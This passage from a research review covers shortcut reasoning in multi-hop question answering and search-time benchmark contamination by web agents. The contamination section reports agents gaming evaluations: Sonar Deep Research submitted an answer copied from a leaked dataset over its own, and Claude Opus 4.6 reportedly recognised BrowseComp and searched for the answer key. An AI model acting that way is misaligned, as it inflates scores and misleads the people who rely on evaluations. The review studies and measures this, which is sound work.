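Not all of these failures are evidence of skipped steps. The second part of a question has the same answer as the whole question and names the bridge entity, so even a model that takes shortcuts should answer it easily. Yet when answers are scored by exact match, between a third and a half of the failures include a wrong answer to the second part. The models were trained on full HotpotQA questions, and the shorter wording may have caused these errors.

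The *True Lies* pattern, in which only the first part is wrong, is better evidence of a shortcut. It occurred in 30% to 33% of the correctly answered questions, depending on the model, though wording may have caused some of these failures. Tang and colleagues also noticed that in the failures, the words of the second part often resembled the text near the answer, as we would expect if the models were matching words.

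Later researchers have extended the method to longer chains of reasoning. *Omanic* (2026) provides 967 four-hop questions, each with four sub-questions and their answers, so that experimenters can see at which step a model fails.

### Disconnected reasoning and the DiRe probe

Before they built MuSiQue, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) proposed a way, in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, to measure how much of any model's score is possible without connecting the facts. They wanted to separate the question of whether some model could answer this way from the question of how much existing models actually do.

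Let C be the full set of paragraphs, and let F be the supporting ones. Trivedi and colleagues split F into two non-empty parts, F₁ and F₂, and run the reader twice:

- with C without F₂, which gives answer a₁ with confidence s(a₁)
- with C without F₁, which gives answer a₂ with confidence s(a₂)

Neither run includes all the evidence. The model meets the condition for disconnected reasoning, or DiRe, if the more confident of its two answers is correct. A set of n supporting paragraphs can be split in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways (one way for two paragraphs, seven for four), and the model needs to succeed on only one split.

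The question in their example is which country gained independence when the cold war started. According to one fact, the cold war started in 1947, and according to another, India became independent that year. Without the cold war fact, a reader can still look for a country that gained independence at a stated time and find India. Without the India fact, it has no good candidate. If the reader answers "India" with confidence 0.8 when the cold war fact is missing, and names another country with confidence 0.3 when the India fact is missing, the more confident answer is correct. The condition then holds, although the reader never had both facts together.

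To turn this into a score, Trivedi and colleagues take the lower of two F1 values for each question and average the result:

disconnected score = mean of min(F1 with all paragraphs, F1 on the probe)

They subtract this from the reader's ordinary score and attribute the rest to combining facts. XLNet, a large language model at the time, had an ordinary F1 score of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points remained after the subtraction. An older, simpler reader scored 60.2 and kept roughly the same number of points. By this measure, most of XLNet's improvement over the older reader came from answering better without connecting the facts.

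Two checks support the probe. A version of XLNet that processed one paragraph at a time scored 67.4, and the probe attributed nearly all of this to disconnected reasoning, as expected for a model that cannot combine information across paragraphs. Trivedi and colleagues also trained the ordinary version on small samples of the probe, up to 5%, to check whether it failed on the probe only because a paragraph was missing. The results hardly changed.

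The exact figure depends on the model. In *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, Guo, Gong and Lai (2022) ran the probe on their own versions of four models. Their XLNet scored 76.2 with all paragraphs and 50.3 on the probe, a drop of 25.9 points. The other three dropped by between 26 and 28 points. In both studies, disconnected reasoning could account for most of the score.

The probe only partly answers the objection about limited readers, because it tests the actual reader but still with evidence missing. If XLNet answers "India" without the cold war fact, it did not need that fact, but it may still have used it when it was there. The 54.4 points are therefore better understood as an upper limit on what XLNet gained by skipping the connection. The 17.5 points come from questions on which the missing paragraph made a difference. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the probe also unfairly penalises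 a model that has already stored a missing fact and connects it correctly. For example, a model that has stored when the cold war began does not need a paragraph that gives the date. This matters more for larger models, which store more facts.

### Making the reader notice what is missing

Trivedi and colleagues also used the missing evidence to build a harder test. They call it contrastive support sufficiency, because the reader has to distinguish a context with enough evidence from similar ones without it. Each question appears in three versions. For the question about India, they would be:

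| Paragraph removed | Required output |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant one | "Sufficient", and the answer India |
| The one that dates the start of the cold war | "Insufficient" |
| The one about India's independence | "Insufficient" |

Removing an irrelevant paragraph from the first version keeps all three the same length. The reader scores zero for the whole question if it gets any of the three labels wrong, and otherwise receives the usual score for its answer. A reader that never connects the facts has trouble with the second version, because it finds India as before and might take a paragraph about a war that began in 1950 as the other fact, even though the years differ.

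To measure how much the transformation reduces the shortcut, Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on probe versions of both datasets, in which the two supporting paragraphs never appeared together. It scored 59.8 F1 on the original dataset's probe and 40.7 on the transformed one's. The transformed dataset therefore lets a strong model score about 19 points less without connecting facts, but this does not mean that a model trained on it skips fewer steps on ordinary questions.

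The remaining 40.7 points show that the transformation is incomplete. A model can sometimes recognise each supporting paragraph without seeing the other, and answer "sufficient" when it has found two. On the original dataset, XLNet identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 without receiving both at once.

Trivedi and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for the lower scores. Scores barely fell when they made three copies of each question and removed only irrelevant paragraphs, so the requirement of three correct outputs did not explain the drop. The "insufficient" labels were also mostly correct, since human annotators found only 2 of 115 questions where another paragraph supplied the missing fact.

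They also compared their transformation with Jiang and Bansal's misleading documents, using a combined F1 score for answers and supporting sentences. A model that could not connect facts scored 47 with the misleading documents, 36 with the transformation and 33 with both.

A high score on the transformed dataset would be fairly good evidence that a model connects facts, since it would have to detect when the connection was missing. A low score is more ambiguous, because a model might connect two facts correctly when it has both and still be poor at detecting whether something is missing.

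### Changing the facts with all the evidence in place

The experiments least open to the objection therefore leave both supporting paragraphs in the context. Jiang and Bansal's experiment does this, but some of its text is unnatural, such as a mention of a technology company called Valencia Street Circuit Limited. In *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) wrote more natural sentences by hand and added them to 50 bridge questions. They used RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, which scored 77.2 F1 on HotpotQA.

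One question asks which government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. Min and colleagues had used the same question to illustrate weak distractors, because the paragraphs mention only one actress with a government position. Ye and colleagues added a sentence saying that Hillary Clinton had served as US secretary of state. Nothing connected Clinton with the film, but RoBERTa changed its answer to "United States secretary".

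They wrote two such sentences for each question, and RoBERTa's answer changed for 56% of the questions. Since the supporting paragraphs were still there, a model that identified the actress first should have kept its answer. But Ye and colleagues found that just reordering the paragraphs often changed the answer, so some of these changes may reflect general instability. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) extends this approach to large language models by adding whole chains of plausible but wrong evidence, and reports that these chains affected even GPT-4.

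Instability cannot explain the other result of Ye and colleagues, because the model's answer stayed the same when it should have changed. They took 50 yes-or-no questions that compare two things, such as whether two films are both documentaries, and replaced the relevant words in the paragraphs to give four versions of each question. If one film became a romance, the correct answer changed from yes to no. For 48% of the questions, RoBERTa gave the same answer to all four versions, so at least one answer was wrong. In those cases it was not comparing the facts, even though the paragraphs contained all of them.

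## Do current language models still skip steps when given retrieved passages?

The readers in those experiments, such as XLNet and RoBERTa, are tiny by today's standards, and researchers had to train each one on a dataset to answer the questions. Newer language models can answer from a prompt alone and can write out their reasoning first. Researchers have repeated several of the earlier tests on these newer models, but mostly on small ones or ones from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

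### Removing the answer from a rewritten context

In some systems, a rewriter, usually a larger language model, condenses the retrieved passages into a short text for the reader, the model that answers the question. This can raise a small reader's score on multi-hop questions by tens of points, and developers usually credit the better organisation of the evidence. Li, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, tested whether the gains come instead from the rewriter putting the answer itself into the text. They found the gold answer in roughly 80% of rewritten texts. When they hid the question from one rewriter, the share of its HotpotQA texts containing the answer fell from 79% to 50%, even though the texts became nearly four times as long.

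Li and colleagues used 1,000 questions at a time from HotpotQA or 2WikiMultiHopQA, with passages that always included the supporting paragraphs. They edited the rewritten texts in four ways and ran the reader again on each version:

- **Remove:** replace every occurrence of the gold answer with a placeholder, the word "MASK" in brackets.
- **Placebo:** put the same placeholder over a random stretch of text that has as many words as the answer but is not the answer.
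- **Insert at the start:** if the text lacks the answer, open it with "Note:" followed by the answer.
- **Insert in the middle:** if the text lacks the answer, add the answer as a sentence of its own about halfway through.

The placebo is there because any damage to a text might lower the score. In one set-up, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote HotpotQA passages for a small reader, Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the answer changed F1 by −44.2 points and the placebo changed it by −11.4, so the part that is specific to the answer is

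−44.2 − (−11.4) = −32.8 points

Li and colleagues repeated this in twelve set-ups, combining four reader-dataset pairs with three rewriting methods. The answer-specific drop was between 28 and 64 points in all twelve. For the simplest rewriting method, the table shows this drop alongside the change in F1 that rewriting initially produced.

| Reader and dataset | Change in F1 from rewriting | Answer-specific change from removal |
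|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | +27.2 | −28.2 to −32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | +38.7 | −30.7 to −33.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, HotpotQA | +7.8 | −41.0 to −49.1 |
| GLM-4.7, HotpotQA | −1.6 | −49.4 to −64.1 |

GLM-4.7 gained nothing from rewriting but lost the most when the answer was removed, so a larger gain in one column does not always mean a larger loss in the other. GLM-4.7 had scored 73.7 on the raw passages, against 39.9 for Qwen3.5-35B, so it had more correct answers to lose. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence about why rewriting helps, despite the paper's title.

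### Dependence without a skipped step

Because this test removes the answer, it shows that readers depend on the answer being there but cannot show that they skipped a step. Sun and colleagues' test, which removes the documents that a model cites, has the same limit. Hiding an intermediate step while leaving the answer in place would be more revealing. The placebo may sometimes do this, but only by chance, because the words it hides are chosen at random.

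It is also unclear whether to judge step-skipping in the reader alone or in the whole system. The rewriter receives the question and all the passages, so it may connect the facts itself and write "Ada Merrick, who designed the Tolvane Lighthouse, was born in Eskerby." The reader then has a single-hop task, for which copying is the right method, so the system could complete both hops even though its reader completes only one.

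The two insertions are a better test of copying. Placing the answer at the start raised F1 in 10 of the 12 set-ups, but by no more than 9.7 points. Placing it in the middle lowered F1 in 9 of the 12, by as much as 13.3 points. Readers that copied any answer string in their input would have gained a lot from both insertions, so these readers were evidently more selective.

This test is weaker than it appears, though, because the rewritten texts that lack the gold answer often belong to yes-or-no questions. With Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, 252 of the 363 texts without the answer did. A reader has little reason to treat a stray "Yes." in the middle of a paragraph as the answer, whereas a stray "Eskerby" would at least fit a question that asks for a town. The insertions rule out indiscriminate copying, but they don't show how often readers copy a name of the right type.

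### A placeholder can reverse the result

Earlier studies of rewriting often masked the answer in the rewritten text and compared the reader's score on that text with its score on the raw passages. If the reader still scored higher on the masked text, researchers took this as a sign that rewriting helps beyond supplying the answer. Li and colleagues tested whether this conclusion depends on the choice of placeholder. They tried five replacements for the answer with Qwen2.5-7B, on questions whose rewritten text contained the answer. The table gives F1 scores.

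| Text that the reader received | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raw passages | 23.9 | 17.5 |
| Rewritten text with the answer | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| Answer replaced by "MASK" in brackets | 20.0 | 21.6 |
| Answer replaced by "REMOVED" in brackets | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| Answer replaced by "the answer was removed" | 17.3 | 11.2 |
| Answer replaced by "thing" | 14.9 | 9.7 |
| Answer replaced by "###" | 17.3 | 14.2 |

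On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the reader scores 4.1 points higher with the usual placeholder than on the raw passages, but between 3.3 and 7.8 points lower with each of the other four. Whether rewriting appears to have a further benefit therefore depends on the placeholder. On HotpotQA, all five placeholders lead to the same conclusion. Li and colleagues did not establish why the usual placeholder behaves differently. The reader may treat it as a blank to fill in from memory.

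The 28-to-64-point drops are less vulnerable to this problem because the removal and the placebo use the same placeholder, so its general effect cancels out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the placeholder might have a special effect where it replaces the answer, which would not cancel out. Masking can also leave traces of the answer. For example, "Scott" may remain elsewhere after "Ridley Scott" is masked. A deliberately broad search flagged possible traces in 11.6% of the masked 2WikiMultiHopQA texts.

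### Removing the first step instead

Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, came closer to testing for skipped steps. They took MuSiQue questions with up to 20 passages each, removed the passage needed for the first hop, and kept the one with the answer. To account for stored knowledge, they also asked the model each first-hop question without any passages, and reported separate results for the cases where it couldn't answer.

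The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in per cent before and after the removal. The second row uses chain-of-thought prompting, an instruction to write out the reasoning before answering. For the third row, the researchers first trained the model on MuSiQue.

| Set-up | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 26.0 → 20.8 | 28.6 → 29.1 | 29.7 → 28.8 |
| Written reasoning first | 40.3 → 14.8 | 38.5 → 27.1 | 24.3 → 24.3 |
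| Trained on MuSiQue | 63.9 → 36.2 | 57.7 → 54.4 | 56.2 → 57.2 |

Without the first passage, the model kept four-fifths of its accuracy on two-hop questions when it answered directly, but little more than a third when it reasoned in writing. Its accuracy without the passage was also lower with written reasoning than with direct answers. Written reasoning seems to have made the model rely on the first hop when the passage was there, and guess less successfully when it was missing.

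On four-hop questions, the removal made little difference in any of the three set-ups. This fits the argument by Trivedi and colleagues that models are more likely to skip the early hops as the chain gets longer.

The models probably kept these scores up largely by using the passages that remained, rather than by recalling the whole answer from memory. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, tested a similar set of models, including Qwen2.5-7B, on two-hop MuSiQue questions and found that accuracy fell almost to zero without any documents.

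Even so, the remaining accuracy is only an upper limit on how often models skip steps, as is the score on Trivedi and colleagues' probe. Average accuracy can also stay the same while some individual answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

### Passages that the model overlooks

A model may also miss a step because of where the relevant passage appears. Most current language models have a causal mask, so they process each word using only the text before it. If the sentence about Merrick's birthplace comes before the one about the lighthouse, the model processes the birthplace before any text links Merrick to the question's subject.

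Huang and colleagues found that the order of the passages matters somewhat after a model is trained on MuSiQue. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.1% with the passages in their original order, 59.5% with the supporting passages in hop order, and 55.7% with them in reverse hop order. When they changed the attention mask so that the passages could inform each other in both directions, the score in the original order rose to 63.0%, and order mattered less. Without this training, neither hop order nor its reverse consistently gave models higher scores, but scores fell as more irrelevant passages were placed between the supporting ones.

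Zhang and colleagues dispute that distance is the cause. Huang and colleagues always put the last-hop passage at the end, so a larger gap also pushed the earlier passages towards the middle of the text, where models tend to overlook things. Zhang and colleagues separated distance from position by dividing 18 passages into three blocks of six. On MuSiQue, accuracy varied by 1.9 points on average when they changed the distance between two supporting passages within a block, and by 8.3 points between blocks.

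Zhang and colleagues also put the two passages in different blocks. Ministral-8B scored 29.7% with both passages in the first block, 18.7% with both in the middle block, and 21.5% with one in each. The last score is below the average of the other two and close to the lower one. They call this the weakest link effect, and it suggests that the model needed both passages for many of its answers. But a model that needed only the last-hop passage would produce the same pattern whenever that passage was in the middle block.

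Much of the loss came from failing to notice a passage rather than from failing to combine two. When the prompt told the models which two documents to use, accuracy for passages in the last block rose by 4.8 to 11.5 points. This is an upper estimate of the loss from missed passages, because the hint also removes the need to search the other 16 documents. Extended reasoning had a similar effect without any hint. When reasoning at length before answering, Qwen3-8B did at least as well with 16 distractors as with the two supporting passages alone. Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't reason this way, fell from 40.5% with the two passages alone to an average of 23.3% with the distractors.

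### The DiRe probe on newer models

The DiRe probe tests whether a model can answer a question when no single run includes all the supporting passages. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies it to four newer models, the strongest of which was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper compares an existing benchmark with its own, CRUMQs.

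Tang and Yang (2024) built the existing benchmark, *MultiHop-RAG*, from 609 news articles published in late 2023. They had GPT-4 restate sentences from the articles as claims, then group two to four claims about the same entity or topic and write a question from each group.

CRUMQs are questions that a given document collection cannot fully answer, so that developers can check whether a system notices the gap. Liu and colleagues generate them in five steps:

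1. A language model extracts topics from the requests that come with the collection and from the documents relevant to them.
2. A program gathers recent articles on each topic from news sites and research archives, to get facts that the collection lacks and that models are unlikely to have stored.
3. Another prompt has a language model write multi-hop questions from groups of two to six text chunks, at least one of which comes from the new articles.
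4. The system searches the original collection for each question, and a language model confirms that the results do not answer it.
5. A language model works through each question with all the evidence and counts the hops. The pipeline discards questions with the wrong number of hops, or with low ratings on criteria such as whether the context is necessary and the answer unique.

For the probe, the models received the new articles as well, so the questions did have answers. Liu and colleagues define a benchmark's cheatability as

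cheatability = F1 on the probe / F1 with all the passages

It reached 96.7% on MultiHop-RAG but no more than 23.6% on CRUMQs. They interpret it as the percentage of a model's performance that comes from disconnected reasoning. (They also describe 96.7% as the share of questions that a model can answer in this way, but a ratio of scores does not give a share of questions.)

### How much of the 96.7% is guessing?

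The make-up of MultiHop-RAG suggests why a missing passage matters so little there.

| Type of question | Number | Usual answer | How a model can manage without all the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 816 | The entity that the passages have in common | One passage may be enough to name it |
| Comparison | 856 | Yes or no | Guess, or check only one side |
| Temporal | 583 | Yes, no, before or after | Guess |
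| Null | 301 | "Insufficient information" | There are no supporting passages to remove |

One inference question asks which platform appears in articles about AI voice replication, "reaction" content and the apps that young people use overnight. The answer is YouTube, and a model that finds it in one article can answer without using the others. Redundant facts in HotpotQA questions allow the same kind of shortcut.

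Comparison and temporal questions, however, are easier to get right by guessing. They make up 56% of the benchmark, and most have only two plausible answers. The probe also tries every way of splitting the supporting passages into two parts and keeps the best result. With two passages there is only one split, so a model that picks between two answers at random each time is right half the time. With three passages there are three splits, and the chance that at least one gives the right answer is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%. With four there are seven, and the chance is 99.2%.

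MultiHop-RAG has 1,078 questions with two pieces of evidence, 779 with three and 398 with four. If the two-answer questions have the same proportions, the coin-flipping model would average about 72% on the probe and 50% with all the passages, giving it a cheatability of 143% from guessing alone. The actual inflation is probably much smaller, because the contexts overlap and a real model's guesses would be less independent than coin flips. Unlike a plain ratio, Trivedi and colleagues' original formula limits the problem by taking the lower of the two scores for each question, so the result can't exceed the ordinary score.

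The null questions may also add to the figure. Liu and colleagues say they used the benchmark unchanged, and their comparison covers 2,556 questions, the total with null questions included. A model that correctly answers a null question with "insufficient information" would give the same answer on the probe.

On the other side of the comparison, the models did badly on CRUMQs even with all the evidence. The best answer score was 31.9, against 84.4 on MultiHop-RAG. If the highest ratio and the highest score on each benchmark came from the same model, the points would divide as follows:

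| | MultiHop-RAG | CRUMQs |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with all the passages | 84.4 | 31.9 |
| F1 on the probe | 81.6 | 7.5 |
| Difference | 2.8 | 24.4 |

Complete evidence also raises scores far more on CRUMQs in absolute terms, so the low scores do not explain the contrast. But they do make the ratio unstable, since three more points on the probe would raise it from 23.6% to about 33%.

A low ratio also doesn't guarantee that a question requires connected steps. "In which towns were Ada Merrick and Paul Renn born?" needs two passages, and a model with only one of them would score much lower. But the two facts are unrelated, so a model can look up each one separately. Liu and colleagues' generator had to use information from several chunks, and this question would meet that requirement. Their results are good evidence that CRUMQs are harder to answer from partial evidence than MultiHop-RAG questions,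 but much weaker evidence about how often Gemini 2.5 Pro skips a step when it has all the passages it needs.

### Steps on paper

Some models write out their reasoning, so readers can also count the steps. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) had people annotate 1,080 answers to questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The answers came from six reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The annotators compared the documents each model used in its reasoning with those the question required.

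The models took unnecessary steps more often than they left out necessary ones. In 45% of its answers to four-hop questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought in irrelevant documents before completing the required reasoning. When the models left out necessary steps, they rarely answered correctly. If they had relied heavily on shortcuts, many of their correct answers should have had missing steps. The clearest exception was comparison questions, where Claude sometimes left out a necessary step and still answered correctly.

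This is the best evidence against widespread step-skipping in newer models, but it is based on what the models wrote. A model might find the answer through a shortcut and then write a full chain of reasoning that leads to it, and the annotators could not have detected this.

Slightly older models looked worse when researchers asked for each step separately, a method already used with HotpotQA. *MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues, 2024) added a further step to existing two-hop questions, such as finding the date three weeks after somebody's birth. GPT-4 answered every sub-question correctly in only 38.7% of cases. This low figure also reflects plain errors, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-4 took shortcuts.

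### The bridge entity inside the model

Researchers can also look for the missing step in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of such work by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which models answered questions without writing any reasoning. The experimenters used Patchscopes, a method that has a language model translate activations into words. Models formed an internal representation of the bridge entity when they reasoned through both hops, but not when the question allowed a direct association between the subject and the answer. Without such shortcuts, performance fell to nearly a third.

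In the lighthouse example, the test would check whether the model's activations represent Ada Merrick before it answers "Eskerby", or whether the model goes straight from the lighthouse to the town. The test could detect a skipped step without removing any evidence, unlike the experiments with missing passages.

However, a model that represents the bridge entity hasn't necessarily completed the step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model often retrieves the right bridge entity and then fails to use it in its later layers. A model could therefore represent Merrick but reach its answer some other way.

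The shortcuts in the Patchscopes experiment also relied on facts the model had stored in training, not on retrieved passages. Pan and colleagues describe another study, closer to retrieval, in which the context contained distractors. Pretrained models tended to guess whichever answer looked plausible on the surface. After further training on the task, they first retrieved the intermediate entity and then used it to find the answer.

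## What happens when a search agent finds the benchmark's own answers on the web?

Besides ordinary text that gives answers away, a search agent on the open web can find the benchmark itself. Researchers publish benchmark questions with their answers, and other people copy them to forums, study sites and data repositories. If such a page listed the lighthouse question with the answer "Eskerby", an agent could probably find it by searching for the question's exact wording, and would not need to learn anything about Merrick.

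In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem search-time contamination. It occurs when an agent retrieves material derived from the evaluation set that contains clues to an answer. Unlike in ordinary data contamination, where the model has processed the test questions in training, the model may first come across them during the test.

### Copies of the test on Hugging Face

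Han and colleagues tested three agents from the search company Perplexity in mid-2025 on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult expert-written questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a page whose address contained the benchmark's name from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models.

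| Benchmark | Contaminated questions | Accuracy on these compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.4% | Over 10 points higher for Sonar Pro, about 20 for Sonar Deep Research |
| SimpleQA | 1.0% to 1.2% | About 7 points higher for two agents, 1.3 for the third |
| GPQA | 1.9% to 4.2% | No higher |

In one run, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of the dataset, and submitted that instead.

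The contaminated questions might also have been easier than the rest. To rule this out, Han and colleagues ran the same questions again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. The second run also showed an effect on GPQA for Sonar Deep Research that the comparison between different questions had missed. The effect on a whole benchmark is small, however, because a loss of 15 points on 3.4% of the questions lowers the overall score by about half a point.

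These rates apply only to Perplexity's agents. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools could not read its dataset previews. The count also leaves out copies on other sites.

### Three levels of leakage

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of leakage and build a detector for each, because a matching web address does not show what an agent learned from the page.

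| Level | What the agent finds | How the detector works |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result whose address suggests a benchmark or an exam site | A program compares the address with a list of patterns |
| Question context | A page with the question's wording or source text, but not the answer | A program finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the question's |
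| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its answer | A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, compares the page with the question and answer |

Under its strict instructions, the third detector must reject pages with a merely similar question and pages of general knowledge from which an agent could deduce the answer.

Human annotators checked only this third detector. On the first 160 questions of the Medbullets benchmark, it found 83% of the cases that the annotators found and raised no false alarms. On another benchmark, MedQA, the annotators reviewed only the cases it had flagged and agreed with 95% of them, so it is unknown how many cases it missed there. The metadata detector is much cruder. Its patterns include the words "question" and "test", which could match the address of an ordinary page about a blood test. This may be one reason it flagged between 30% and 74% of the questions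 in each benchmark.

Wang and colleagues ran their main experiment on Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and reasoning can be inspected. The table combines their counts for all questions with explicit answer leakage.

| Medical benchmark | Questions | Answer found on the web | Accuracy on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 94.9% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 97.6% |
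| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 88.9% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 97.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 100% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 73.9% |

MedMCQA has by far the most leakage. Its questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, and many websites reprint such questions for students. Wang and colleagues write that accuracy exceeds 95% once the agent finds the answer, however hard the task is. Their own counts show this for three benchmarks and very nearly for MedMCQA, but not for Medbullets or MedXpertQA.

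Finding the question without its answer did not seem to help the agent. On MedMCQA, it scored only 62% on questions where this happened. It may have searched for the exact wording mainly when it was stuck.

They also compared the agent's tentative answers just before and just after it found an explicit answer. On MedMCQA, the share that were correct rose from 19% to 79%. Comparing each question with itself removes differences in difficulty. But turns without a tentative answer counted as wrong, so the 19% is too low, and part of the rise comes from the agent giving an answer at all.

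### Where the 4% comes from

Wang and colleagues report that leakage inflates scores by up to 4%, with the maximum on the Humanity's Last Exam subset. They do not explain the calculation, but the figure matches the agent's score on all 149 questions minus its score on the 77 questions without metadata leakage:

24.83 − 20.78 = 4.05 points

This uses the agent's score on the 77 questions to estimate what it would have scored without leakage, which is fair only if they are as difficult as the other 72. The table applies the same subtraction to every benchmark. The last column instead removes only the questions for which the agent found an explicit answer.

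| Benchmark | Score on all questions | Change in score attributed to metadata leakage | Change attributed to explicit answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 87.3% | −2.9 | +2.6 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 94.9% | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Medbullets | 76.2% | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| MedQA | 91.3% | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam subset | 24.8% | +4.1 | +1.5 |
| MedXpertQA | 40.6% | +3.0 | +0.3 |

For MedMCQA and MedQA, the method used to get the 4% figure would imply that leakage lowered the agent's score. More likely, the questions with metadata leakage were harder for the agent.

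The 4% is also doubtful. On 66 of the 72 questions with metadata leakage, the agent found neither the question's context nor an explicit answer, yet it still scored 27.3%. Most of the apparent inflation therefore comes from questions where the detectors found nothing to copy. The agent found explicit answers to only three questions and got them all right. Even if it would otherwise have failed all three, those answers raised its overall score by at most 3/149, or 2.0 points. The detector may have missed some leaks, but chance could also explain the result. Scores on questions with and without metadata leakage differ by 8.4 points, with a standard error of about 7.

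MedMCQA provides better evidence of inflation because the agent found explicit answers to so many of its questions. Removing those questions lowers the agent's score by 2.6 points. This estimate has the same weakness, though, because questions that many websites copy may be easier or harder than the rest.

A high leakage rate does not necessarily inflate scores much. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% on those 100 questions with search and 97% without, so it could have gained very little from the leaks.

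### The same questions with and without the leak

A sounder test is to run the same questions twice, as Han and colleagues did. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) did this for five agents on BrowseComp, the benchmark of hard-to-find facts. It counted a run as leaked only if a pattern search flagged it and a language model confirmed that the retrieved text closely matched the question. It then blocked known sources of leaked answers and restricted the agents' access to local files.

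| Agent | Leaked runs | Accuracy on leaked questions, before and after blocking | Overall accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |

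These results show that comparing scores on leaked questions with scores on the others can misstate the effect of leakage. Before blocking, Apodex-mini scored about 17 points higher on leaked questions than on the others, but its score on them fell by only 5 points after blocking. Most of its advantage came from the leaked questions being easier for it. Agents-A1 scored about 32 points higher on leaked questions before blocking and lost 45 points on them afterward, so the comparison would have understated the effect.

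Blocking a site can also remove useful pages and change which other pages the agent finds. Luo and Peng (2026) avoided this in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* by planting the leak themselves. They gave three models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the same HotpotQA questions and had them search for the evidence under three conditions: no planted answer, a document that stated the correct answer, and a matching document that stated a wrong one.

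| Model | No planted answer | Correct answer planted | Wrong answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

One question asks who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. A model answered wrongly on its own, but gave the correct answer, Alain Robbe-Grillet, when a planted document contained his name, and a false one when the document contained that name instead. Differences in difficulty cannot explain such results, because the question is the same each time.

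The planted answers also hid a difference between models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.0 points higher than Qwen2.5-14B without planted answers but 0.6 points lower with correct ones, and the 0.6-point gap is well within the margin of error. The experiment doesn't show how often agents find such answers on the real web, and Luo and Peng could build suitable documents mainly for questions with short answers.

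### Anthropic's correction to its BrowseComp scores

Developers have found leaks in their own published results. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, after improving its detection of cheating. In the best configuration, in which one agent delegates searches to others, 11 of the 1,266 BrowseComp answers were what Anthropic calls unintended solutions. In at least one run, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model recognised the benchmark and deliberately searched for the answer key.

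Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the 11 questions again. The model still answered 8 correctly, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered the score by nearly 0.9 points. When Anthropic repeated the procedure for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also had 11 flagged answers, only 5 remained correct and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. A model that scores 82% would get about 9 of 11 average questions right, so the leaked questions were probably harder than most. An agent that struggles with a question searches longer and has more chances to find a leak.

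### Blocklists

Blocking sites is the easiest remedy. It works with existing benchmarks and leaves the agent on the live web, but someone has to keep the blocklist up to date. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA already had restricted access and included marker strings so that developers could filter out copies. Han and colleagues found that users had uploaded unrestricted copies anyway, some with the markers removed.

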